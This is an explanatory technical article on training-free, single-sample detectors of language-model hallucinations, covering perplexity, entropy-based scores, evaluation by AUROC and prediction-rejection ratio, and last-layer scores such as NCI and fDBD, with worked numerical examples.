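# Training-free, single-sample detectors for language model hallucinations: what they offer and their limits

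## What is a training-free, single-sample detector, and how is it judged?

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting what comes next. They sometimes write statements that are fluent, plausible and wrong, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores each answer for how likely it is to be wrong, so that a person or another program can check or discard the doubtful ones. A training-free, single-sample detector bases its score only on the numbers that the model already computes while writing one answer. Other detectors look for evidence in outside sources, ask the model the same question several times and compare the replies, or use a classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

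### How a model writes an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates an answer one token at a time, and each new token takes one forward pass, a run of the text through the model's layers. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector called the token's hidden state at that layer.

The hidden state from the last layer goes into the language head, a linear layer with one weight vector for every token in the vocabulary. The head produces a raw score, or logit, for each token that could come next:

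logit(v) = w(v) · h + b(v)

Here h is the hidden state, w(v) is the weight vector for token v, and b(v) is a constant, which is zero in some models. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats this step as ordinary classification, with the vocabulary as the set of classes. The difference from image classification is scale, since an image classifier has at most a few thousand classes and a language model's vocabulary can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

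Probabilities come last. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to 1. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The program then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the one with the highest logit, while stochastic decoding draws at random according to the probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The chosen token joins the text and the next pass begins. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, write the probability of a whole output as a product over these steps:

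P(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Generating a 200-token answer takes about 200 forward passes, so the common label "single-pass" is confusing. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) uses it to mean that the model does not run again after generating one output normally. The detector may still do some arithmetic on the hidden states, logits or probabilities from that generation.

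P(True), a popular method, is a borderline case. It prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct, then measures the probability of the reply "True". Liu and colleagues count it as a single-sample method because it needs only one answer to the original question. It doesn't meet Chatterjee and colleagues' stricter definition, because the model has to process a second prompt.

### What counts as a hallucination

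The word "hallucination" has meant different things in different tasks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces it to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in automatic summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. They also separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor rules out.

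Later work on language models distinguishes factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the first as statements that conflict with real-world facts or invent them, and the second as output that departs from the user's instructions, a supplied text, or the model's own earlier reasoning.

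An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to the supplied text. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text says Google was founded in 2001, but the model correctly answers 1998. An answer of 2001 would have been faithful to the text but false. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, handle such cases by judging each answer against stated evidence, which is a supplied or retrieved text for faithfulness and world knowledge as of a certain date for factuality.

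Studies of detectors often use a much simpler definition of hallucination. Liu and colleagues count any response outside the set of correct responses as a hallucination. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, likewise include factual errors, reasoning mistakes and inconsistencies. By this definition, a multiplication error halfway through a math problem is a hallucination if it makes the answer wrong.

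Some researchers object to merging factuality and hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts an earlier proposal to separate them, on the grounds that checking a fact requires an outside authority, whereas a hallucination is a mismatch between the response and the evidence the model should have used. This objection to the terminology seems fair, but it matters less for interpreting the results, as long as readers remember that "detects hallucinations" usually means "tells incorrect answers from correct ones".

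Judging a detector also requires deciding which answers are correct. Kang and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Comparing the answer's wording with a reference takes little computation but can miss a correct paraphrase. Asking another language model to judge handles paraphrases better, but it takes more computation and introduces that model's biases. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to sort every response into correct, hallucination or abstention. It then excludes the abstentions, so they don't affect a detector's result.

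### Trained or not, one answer or several

The main families of detectors differ in whether they require fitting a component to examples and whether they need more than one answer.

| | One answer | Several answers |
|---|---|---|
| **No training** | Perplexity, NCI, fDBD, HIDE | SelfCheckGPT, lexical similarity, semantic entropy |
| **Training** | SAPLMA, GURI | Semantic entropy probes (several answers during training only) |

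Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own tokens, on average. Liu and colleagues adapted two scores, NCI and fDBD, from out-of-distribution detection, the task of detecting when an image classifier's input is unlike its training data. HIDE, by Chatterjee and colleagues, measures how strongly the hidden states of the answer depend on those of the question.

SelfCheckGPT, lexical similarity and semantic entropy all require several answers. SelfCheckGPT tests whether the other answers support or contradict the main one, lexical similarity compares their wording, and semantic entropy groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. SAPLMA is a trained detector, or probe, that uses hidden states. GURI, from Goldshtein and colleagues, is a small trained network that uses the probabilities and identities of candidate tokens.

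Few methods fall in the remaining cell. Semantic entropy probes are trained to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state, and creating the training targets requires several answers per question. Kang and colleagues therefore list them as a multi-sample method. Li and colleagues list them as not needing multiple samples, which is true of the finished probe.

Of the 16 detectors that Li and colleagues list, seven involve some training or fitting and six need several answers. Only three need neither, and two of those ask the model an extra question about its own answer. Perplexity is the only training-free detector in the benchmark that works strictly from a single generation, so even a broad comparison like this one covers few training-free, single-sample detectors.

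Someone installing a training-free detector may still need some labelled answers, even though there is no classifier to fit. Belikova and Rykov point out that uncertainty scores typically still need a calibrated threshold. One version of fDBD also has a setting for how many rival tokens to consider, which Liu and colleagues chose using examples with known correct answers.

These methods don't need a labelled training set, which is expensive to build and may not suit the next model or subject area. They also don't need the model to generate further answers, so they require little more computation than ordinary use. The added delay is small. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Liu and colleagues measured 31.94 milliseconds per token without a detector, 32.54 with NCI and 32.71 with fDBD, an increase of about 2%. Chatterjee and colleagues report that HIDE took about 51% less computing time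 than multi-sample methods on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### What the detector has access to

A detector also depends on how much of the model its user can see. Researchers commonly distinguish three levels.

- **Black-box** access means text only. A user can read the answer, ask for others, or ask the model how sure it is.
- **Gray-box** access adds probabilities. The provider returns the probability of each generated token and often those of a few leading alternatives.
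- **White-box** access opens up the internal states, including hidden states and attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In practice this means running an open-weight model, or being the company that runs a closed one.

The boundaries between access levels vary a little from author to author. Belikova and Rykov use only two levels and count token probabilities as white-box access. Kang and colleagues classify P(True) as a black-box method, while Li and colleagues classify it as gray-box.

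Whether a detector needs training is separate from how much access to the model it needs. GURI is trained but needs only gray-box access. Its standard form uses the ten most probable candidates at each step, so Goldshtein and colleagues could run it on OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1. NCI and fDBD need no training, but they require the last hidden state and the weights of the language head, which commercial interfaces to frontier models do not supply. A user of a closed model could instead pass the finished text through a separate open-weight model and read that model's hidden states. Belikova and Rykov warn against treating this as equivalent, because the signal then comes from a model that did not write the answer.

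More access does not guarantee a better detector. On the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Li and colleagues found average AUROC scores (explained below) of 66.47% for gray-box methods, 66.07% for black-box methods and 65.91% for white-box methods. Individual white-box methods ranged from 56.67% to 75.45%. How a method uses its signal appears to matter more than how deep in the model the signal originates, at least for models of this size.

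### From a score to a decision

Most of these methods compute a score for each token and combine the scores into one for the whole answer. Liu and colleagues, for example, average the scores over all generation steps. The combined score ranks whole answers but does not show which sentence contains the mistake.

A score becomes a detector once someone sets a threshold for flagging answers. Suppose a method gives each of a model's seven answers an uncertainty score, where higher means riskier. The three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four right answers score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.45 flags two wrong answers and one right one. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all three wrong answers but also flags two right ones. Some papers use the opposite scale, where lower means riskier, and flag answers that score below the threshold.

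Since every threshold gives a different trade-off, researchers mostly report measures that do not depend on one.

### AUROC

The most common of these measures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers that a detector catches against the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one.

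Three wrong and four right answers form 12 pairs. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 each score above all four right answers. The wrong answer at 0.3 scores above the right answers at 0.2 and 0.1 but below those at 0.5 and 0.4. So 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 of the 12 pairs are in the correct order, or 83%.

Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A result below 50% means that the score tends to rank answers in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues found that P(True) scored 39.38% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model tended to endorse its wrong answers more strongly than its right ones.

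AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling all the scores, or taking their logarithms, leaves it unchanged, so it can compare a method whose scores lie between 0 and 1 with one whose scores have no limit. For the same reason, a good AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.6 corresponds to a 60% chance of error, and it does not show where to set the threshold.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

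The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when the score is used to discard the most doubtful ones. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, describes the calculation. The procedure sorts the outputs by uncertainty, rejects a growing share starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average quality of the rest. It then compares the area under this curve with the areas for two reference strategies, random rejection and an oracle that always rejects the worst output first.

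PRR = (area for the detector − area for random rejection) / (area for the oracle − area for random rejection)

A value of 1 means the detector matches the oracle, and 0 means it does no better than rejecting answers at random. A negative value means the remaining answers are worse than those random rejection would leave.

In the example of seven answers, 57% are right before any are rejected. Rejecting the answer scored 0.9 raises this to 67%, and rejecting the one scored 0.6 raises it to 80%. The next answer rejected, scored 0.5, is right, so the figure falls to 75%. The oracle would have reached 100% after three rejections. Averaging the curves over every step from no rejections to six gives a PRR of about 0.71.

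PRR divides by the gap between oracle and chance to correct for how often the model was right. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) mainly uses PRR because it remains reliable when a dataset has far more right answers than wrong ones, or the reverse. PRR can also use graded quality scores, such as for a partly correct summary, whereas AUROC requires each answer to be labeled right or wrong.

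PRR can change depending on where the rejection curve stops. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of when a small model should hand a decision to a larger one, stops the curve at 50% rejection because quality tends to look misleadingly high when few answers remain. In the seven-answer example, stopping after three rejections lowers the PRR from 0.71 to about 0.67, although the scores are the same.

AUROC and PRR usually rank detectors similarly, but not always. Kang and colleagues tested detectors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. MARS, a single-sample score that gives more weight to the tokens that carry the answer, had an AUROC of 0.763 and a PRR of 0.635. Kernel language entropy, a multi-sample method, had a higher AUROC (0.792) but a lower PRR (0.596). If a paper reports only one measure, the ranking of these two methods therefore depends on which one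 it reports.

Comparing scores between papers is even riskier. Belikova and Rykov argue that a reported score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector, since the questions, the labels and the measure all affect it. If one detector has an AUROC of 75% on mathematics problems in one study and another has 70% on trivia in a different study, readers can't tell which detector is better. A fair comparison requires both detectors to score the same answers from the same model, with the same labels used to evaluate them.

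## What do token probabilities reveal about a wrong answer?

The simplest single-sample scores use only the probabilities the model assigned to tokens as it generated the answer. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer, it tends to spread its probability over several possible tokens, so a low probability can signal an error. The scores differ in how they combine the token probabilities into one number, and this choice can change which of two answers looks riskier.

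### Sequence probability and perplexity

Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so a high value means the model was likely to write exactly this text. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. For example, a 200-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a sequence probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Programs therefore usually work with the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum of penalties, one per token. A higher total means a less likely answer.

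Longer answers collect more penalties. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that the probability of a sequence shrinks exponentially with its length while the negative logarithm grows linearly. The usual correction is to average the logarithms:

length-normalised probability = exp[(log p(1) + … + log p(T)) / T]

Here p(1) to p(T) are the probabilities of the answer's T tokens, and the result is their geometric mean. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, so the two scores rank answers by risk in the same order, with higher perplexity meaning higher risk. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) explains higher values as an effective number of choices. For example, an average penalty of 2 per token gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing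 evenly among about seven tokens at each step.

Perplexity can be computed over the question as well as the answer. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) computes it over only the generated tokens, so that an oddly worded question does not make the answer look doubtful.

Three made-up answers show how the scores can disagree.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Length-normalised probability | Perplexity |
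|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.865 | 1.16 |
| B | 0.95, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.271 | 0.647 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.99, one hundred times | 0.366 | 0.990 | 1.01 |

B ranks as riskier than A by both scores because of its one doubtful token. C ranks as riskier than A by sequence probability but as the safest of the three by perplexity. At 200 tokens and the same confidence per token, C would have a sequence probability of 0.134, about half that of B, and its perplexity would still be 1.01.

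### Whether to correct for length

Most studies treat the length correction as an obvious improvement, but Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that it does harm. Their argument starts from proper scoring rules, which are ways of grading a probability forecast so that the true probabilities get the best expected grade. Researchers usually assume the logarithmic rule. It leads to the entropy of the whole distribution of possible answers, and estimating that takes several samples. Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one rule instead, which considers only whether an output is the most likely one. The model's uncertainty then becomes

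1 − P(most likely answer)

This requires only one answer, but it has to be the most likely one, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. The G-NLL score therefore approximates it with the negative log-probability of the answer from greedy decoding, which may not be the most likely. Suppose the most likely first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, which gives that answer a probability of 0.30. A first token at 0.4 followed by one at 0.9 would give 0.36, but greedy decoding misses that answer because it always picks the most likely next token. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) likewise describes the uncorrected score as theoretically justified and greedy decoding as the practical substitute.

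Aichberger and colleagues report that G-NLL matches or beats established measures across a range of models and tasks, but its derivation has two gaps. It leaves out uncertainty about whether the model learned the right probabilities, because that is too hard to estimate. It also applies to one exact string of words. A long explanation can have thousands of equally good wordings, each with a tiny probability, so a low probability for one of them is weak evidence of whether the explanation is right. The theory seems most useful for answers of a few words.

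Averaging may not remove the effect of length either. *REFA* (2024), a paper on training models from human preferences, conjectures that for some sets of responses the average penalty per token falls as responses get longer. If so, perplexity would tend to make long answers look safer than they are.

### Looking at the alternatives

Sequence probability and perplexity use only the probability of each token the model picked. Two other scores use the rest of the distribution.

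Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the model's top candidate at each step, usually averaged over the answer. With greedy decoding, the score is an ordinary average of the token probabilities. For answer B it would be 0.733, compared with a length-normalised probability of 0.647. Perplexity therefore penalises a single doubtful token more heavily. (The abbreviation MSP can mean either maximum softmax probability or maximum sequence probability, which is the probability of the most likely whole answer.)

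Token entropy takes every candidate into account. At each step it is

H = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens the maximum is 17 bits. Mean token entropy, also called length-normalised entropy, averages H over the answer.

Suppose the program picks a token with a probability of 0.30. If one other token has the remaining 0.70, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If seven other tokens have 0.10 each, it is 2.85 bits. Perplexity is the same in both cases because it uses only the probability of the chosen token. When the program samples at random, perplexity therefore depends on which token is drawn, whereas the entropy at a given step does not.

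All of these scores are computed from probabilities, which the softmax function produces by discarding the overall magnitude of the logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10, for example, produce the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, attribute the poor performance of probability-based scores to this loss, and some newer methods use the logits directly.

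### Doubt about facts and freedom of wording

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, explain why entropy should be higher when a model is wrong. The context leaves only a few plausible next tokens when the training data supports an answer well, but probability spreads over more tokens when that support is weak, which raises entropy. A model completing "Marie Curie was born in" might put nearly all its probability on "Warsaw", but for an obscure chemist it might split that probability among a dozen cities. Whichever city it picks will then have a low probability and will probably be wrong.

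Probability also spreads out when there are many good ways to continue. An answer about Curie could open with "She", "Marie", "Curie" or "Born", and all four could lead to "Warsaw". Entropy ignores what the candidates mean, so four openings for the same fact raise it as much as four competing facts with the same probabilities. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) reports that uncertainty over style or phrasing can cause false alarms, especially near the beginning of an answer.

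Some scores, such as MARS, are designed to separate the two kinds of hesitation. CCP, as Cui and colleagues describe it, examines how the candidates at each step relate in meaning, to isolate uncertainty about the facts. Such methods need a way to judge meaning, which token probabilities alone do not provide. None of these methods helps with mistakes that the model makes confidently.

### The entropy production rate

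Moslonka and colleagues designed the entropy production rate (EPR) for gray-box access to only a few candidates' probabilities. It takes three steps:

1. Collect the probabilities of the top K candidates at each position. The main tests use K = 15.
2. Add up −p × log₂ p over those candidates.
3. Average the results over all tokens in the answer.

EPR is thus mean token entropy without the least likely candidates. The missing part is small. In 180,000 tokens from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the candidates outside the top ten typically shared less than 0.01% of the probability. The temperature setting also has little direct effect on the calculation, because common software returns the probabilities it computes before applying temperature. Temperature still affects which tokens the program picks, and therefore which text EPR scores.

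A second version, weighted EPR (WEPR), is learned, so it is not training-free. It gives each rank its own weight, so the second candidate's contribution can count for more or less than the tenth's. It also adds a weighted term for each rank's highest contribution anywhere in the answer, since one point of high uncertainty can indicate a hallucination even when uncertainty is low elsewhere. With K = 15, WEPR has 31 weights, fitted by logistic regression to answers already marked right or wrong.

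The tests used four open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, sampled at a temperature of 1. Another language model marked the answers, and human annotators agreed with it on 95.7% of 1,333 cases. WEPR learned its weights from TriviaQA and was tested on other TriviaQA questions and on WebQuestions, a second set of short factual questions. The figures are AUROC percentages.

| Model | TriviaQA, EPR | TriviaQA, WEPR | WebQuestions, EPR | WebQuestions, WEPR |
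|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 65.4 | 72.6 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 75.4 | 84.1 | 68.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4 14.7B | 78.2 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 66.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74.6 | 82.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |

Training added about 7 points on average on TriviaQA and 4 on WebQuestions, but the change of dataset mattered more. EPR lost between 7 and 16 points on WebQuestions, even though it has no weights that could have adapted to TriviaQA. An entropy score's AUROC on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another, even when both datasets contain questions with short factual answers.

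Moslonka and colleagues also wrote 50 questions about one 81-page financial report and had the models answer with and without the relevant pages. EPR distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 73.1% to 91.0%. This is encouraging for systems that look up documents before answering, but the test used only one report and measured whether the model lacked the source, not whether its answer was wrong.

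### A score based on the distribution of entropies

Villani and colleagues also use the peak as well as the average, but without learned weights. Their calibrated entropy score (CES) works as follows:

1. Collect the entropies of all tokens in a pool of earlier answers from the model.
2. For any entropy z, let F(z) be the share of tokens in the pool with an entropy of z or less.
3. For a new answer, find the mean entropy and the maximum entropy.
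4. Combine them: CES = √[F(mean) × F(maximum)].

A higher score means more risk. If an answer's mean entropy is higher than 70% of the pool and its maximum entropy is higher than 95%, its score is √(0.70 × 0.95) = 0.82. An answer with the same mean but a maximum higher than only 75% of the pool would score 0.72.

In the supervised version, the pool contains only answers judged correct. The unsupervised version includes every answer, so it needs no labels. It counts as training-free, although it needs a collection of past answers before it can score a new one.

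The researchers tested ten models on eight datasets, mostly with 500 questions each. Six models were open-weight, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and four were OpenAI models available only through an interface. They first compared the token entropies of right and wrong answers. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, and in all 80 after the researchers removed the difference in means. The shape of the distribution therefore carries some information, but only a little. The largest gap between the two cumulative curves had a median of only 10 percentage points.

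The gain in detection was even smaller. Unsupervised CES had a median AUROC of 65.3%, against 65.2% for both perplexity and mean token entropy. When the methods were compared within each combination, CES had an advantage of about 0.7 points, which was consistent enough to be statistically significant but too small for most users to notice.

The results for perplexity and mean token entropy are also identical to three decimal places in all 80 combinations. The two formulas measure different things, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The software may have computed perplexity from the entropies. It is safest to read the study as a comparison of CES with mean entropy.

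Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build the pool and to measure accuracy. This probably did not inflate the results much, because replacing half of the supervised pool with tokens from wrong answers changed the median AUROC by only 0.02 points. That small change also suggests that most of the useful signal comes from the mean and the maximum, and little from calibrating them against correct answers.

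The paper also proves that the error rates of CES fall exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that token entropies are independent draws, from one distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. In a simulation that drew tokens this way, both error rates were roughly 30% to 40% at about 10 tokens and below 0.1% at 1,000. In real answers, token entropies are not independent, because some questions allow more freedom of wording than others, and this affects every token in the answer. Extra length does not average that effect away. The real answers in the study were also short, with a median of 4 to 15 tokens depending on the dataset, so the near-perfect detection of long answers remains a prediction.

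### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over a series of steps, in any order. At every step, the model computes a probability distribution for each position. This produces far more entropy values than ordinary generation, and a detector has to select among them.

Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, count a token's entropy only at the step when the model reveals it, meaning when it replaces the mask with an actual token. They add up these entropies and give more weight to later steps:

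TRE = Σ (t / N) × (total entropy of the tokens revealed at step t)

N is the number of steps. Across three question-answering datasets, the score's average AUROC was 82.7% on LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, and 81.1% on Dream, which has 7 billion. Scores designed for left-to-right models transferred badly, with perplexity reaching only 54.9% on LLaDA and mean token entropy 57.8%.

Weighting the later steps contributes little, since giving every step the same weight lowered the AUROC by about one point at most. The choice of tokens appears to matter more. On TriviaQA with LLaDA, the average entropy of all positions in the late steps scored 64.0%, against 82.2% for TRE. But TRE also adds entropies instead of averaging them, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of tokens. A sum can grow simply because an answer is longer, and Weng and colleagues did not compare TRE with answer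 length alone.

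## How do scores taken from the model's last layer work?

Perplexity and entropy use the probabilities that a model computes just before it picks a token. Other scores use the logits, the last hidden state and the weights of the language head, from which the model computes those probabilities. Several of these other scores come from research on image classifiers, which also make confident mistakes.

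### Out-of-distribution detection

An image classifier can assign an image only to one of the classes it was trained on. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, including cats and trucks. A classifier trained on it will label even a photograph of a house number as one of those ten. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such images. The obvious score is the top softmax probability, but it can be very high even for an image unlike anything in the training data.

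Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed an energy score instead:

E = −log Σ exp(logit(c))

The sum runs over all classes c. A lower energy suggests a more familiar image. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier gave a top probability of 1.00 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to an image of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11 respectively. The probabilities barely differed because softmax discards the logits' overall level.

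The researchers tested six sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy. Average AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets. *TriScore* (2026) identifies a weakness in the energy score: some classes get larger logits for every image, so energy partly reflects which class the network predicted. TriScore subtracts each class's average logit first to correct for this.

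### Tokens as classes

In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues treat next-token prediction as classification, which lets them apply such detectors to text, using the hidden state in place of the image's features. The analogy is loose, because a CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct class for a house number, while a language model's vocabulary contains the tokens for the right answer, and the question may be ordinary. Liu and colleagues justify the analogy by arguing that both kinds of detection amount to measuring a model's uncertainty. That is a good reason to try these scores on text, but their success with images is not evidence that they will work there.

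The paper's first author, Litian Liu, had designed both NCI and fDBD for image classifiers with Yao Qin.

### NCI: alignment with a token's weights

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, start from a pattern in classifiers that have trained until they make no errors on their training images. The features of all images in a class shrink towards a single point. Seen from μ, the mean of all training features, that point lies in the same direction as the class's weight vector. For a training image of class c with features h, this means

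h − μ ≈ λ × w(c)

where λ is a positive number. Training never pulled the features of unfamiliar images into line in this way, so they should be less well aligned. Full collapse takes long training, but the tendency appears early. After 50 passes through CIFAR-10, the detector separated familiar images from house numbers with an AUROC of 94.4%, against 91.3% for the top softmax probability.

For a language model, the score at one step is

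NCI = cos(w, h − μ) × |w|

Here h is the last hidden state, w is the weight vector of the token with the highest logit, and |w| is that vector's length. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A higher score means more confidence. The original image detector also adds a multiple of the length of h, because unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors. The language-model version omits that term.

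Neural collapse, the theory behind NCI, fits language models poorly. Their training error cannot reach zero, because the same text can continue in several ways. Full collapse also spaces the class directions equally, which requires at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes. In a language model the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and these usually far outnumber the dimensions of a hidden state. The theory therefore motivates the score but does not guarantee that it works for language models.

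### fDBD: distance to a different choice

The space of possible hidden states divides into regions according to which token has the highest logit. fDBD (fast decision boundary detector) measures how far the hidden state is from the regions of other tokens. If the distance is short, the choice of token was nearly undecided, because a small change to the hidden state would give another token the highest logit.

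The exact distance to a region takes a slow search to find, so Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, use a shortcut. Token c can win only if it beats the current leader, a. The two tie along a flat boundary, and the distance from the hidden state to that boundary is

D(c) = [logit(a) − logit(c)] / |w(a) − w(c)|

The true distance cannot be shorter than this, because c must also score higher than every other token. The formula is exact for the nearest boundary. Its relative error was below 1.5% in tests on an image classifier. Classification took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without the formula, whereas an iterative search took 992 milliseconds.

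Liu and Qin also found that features far from the mean tend to be far from the boundaries, whether the image is familiar or not. They therefore divide by the distance from the mean:

fDBD = average over c of D(c) / |h − μ|

On CIFAR-10 this had an average AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 91.8% for energy and 90.1% for the top softmax probability.

### A worked example

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and no biases. The hidden state is (2, 1), and μ is the origin. The logits are 2, 1 and −2, so A is the most likely token.

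- NCI is the cosine of the angle between (1, 0) and (2, 1), times the length of (1, 0), which is 1. That gives 2/√5 = 0.894.
- The distance to the boundary with B is (2 − 1)/√2 = 0.707.
- The distance to the boundary with C is (2 + 2)/2 = 2.
- fDBD is the average of the two distances, 1.354, divided by the state's length, √5. That gives 0.605.

The distance to C underestimates how far the state must move to reach C's region. The nearest point on the boundary between A and C is (0, 1), but B has the highest logit there. The nearest point of C's region is the origin, 2.236 units from the state.

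Doubling the state to (4, 2) keeps its direction but doubles every logit.

| Score | State (2, 1) | State (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Energy | −2.33 | −4.13 |
| NCI | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| fDBD | 0.605 | 0.605 |

When there are no biases and μ is at the origin, NCI is the top logit divided by the state's length, and fDBD is the average cosine between the state and the vectors w(a) − w(c). Both scores then depend only on the state's direction. Lengthening the state can therefore make the model look more confident when measured by its probabilities and energy, but it doesn't change NCI or fDBD.

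### How much length is there to remove?

In a real language model the state's length cannot vary so freely. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the normalisation that virtually all widely used models apply just before the language head. The common version, RMS normalisation, rescales the state to a length equal to the square root of its number of dimensions. For a state of 4,096 numbers the length is always 64, apart from a tiny correction that prevents division by zero. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a separate learned constant, or gain, which stretches the sphere of possible states into an ellipse.

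After this stretching, states can differ in length, but a state's direction determines its length. Suppose a two-dimensional model has gains of 2 and 1. Normalisation gives every state a length of √2, so (1, 1) is possible, and the gains turn it into (2, 1), the state in the example above. The state (4, 2) is impossible because it would have to come from (2, 2), which is too long.

In such a model, dividing by length only evens out length differences between states that point in different directions. If all the gains were equal, every state would have the same length, and NCI without mean subtraction would rank steps in the same order as the raw top logit. How much the division helps in practice depends on how unequal the gains are, and Liu and colleagues did not test their scores without the division. The doubling example therefore explains the formulas, but the effect it illustrates is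 probably not the main reason the scores do better than perplexity.

Normalisation may also make the omitted length term in NCI less useful for language models, since little independent information about length is left.

### Replacing the training mean

Both scores need μ, the mean of the features over the training data. That is rarely available for a language model, because companies often keep the training text secret and it is too large to process again. Liu and colleagues argue that in a well-trained classifier the mean lies near the point where the classifier is least decided. They use the state at which the logits vary least across the vocabulary:

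z* = −(WᵀPW)⁺ WᵀP b

W is the matrix of weight vectors and b is the list of biases. P subtracts a list's average from each number in it, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when a matrix has no ordinary inverse.

In the three-token example, if C had a bias of 2, a state (x, y) would have logits x, y and 2 − x. All three are equal at (1, 1), so the centre would move there from the origin. When every bias is zero, the formula puts the centre at the origin.

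Liu and colleagues tested this replacement with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one example, the question is where a revolving door would serve as a security measure, and the model writes a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing "bank". This model's language head has no biases, so the replacement subtracts nothing.

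NCI had an AUROC of 66.07% with the origin as its centre and 62.79% with a mean computed from the CSQA training questions, slightly worse than perplexity at 63.23%. This is a good reason not to use a mean from one small dataset, but it does not test the argument that the true training mean lies near the least-decided point, because the states from CSQA questions represent only a narrow part of the model's training data.

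### Limiting the alternatives

If applied unchanged to a language model, fDBD would average the distances to more than 100,000 boundaries. Most belong to tokens with no chance of being chosen, such as stray symbols in the middle of a sentence. These boundaries are always far away, so their distances could outweigh the few that matter. Liu and colleagues therefore average over only the k tokens with the highest logits after the top token, which also reduces the arithmetic at each step.

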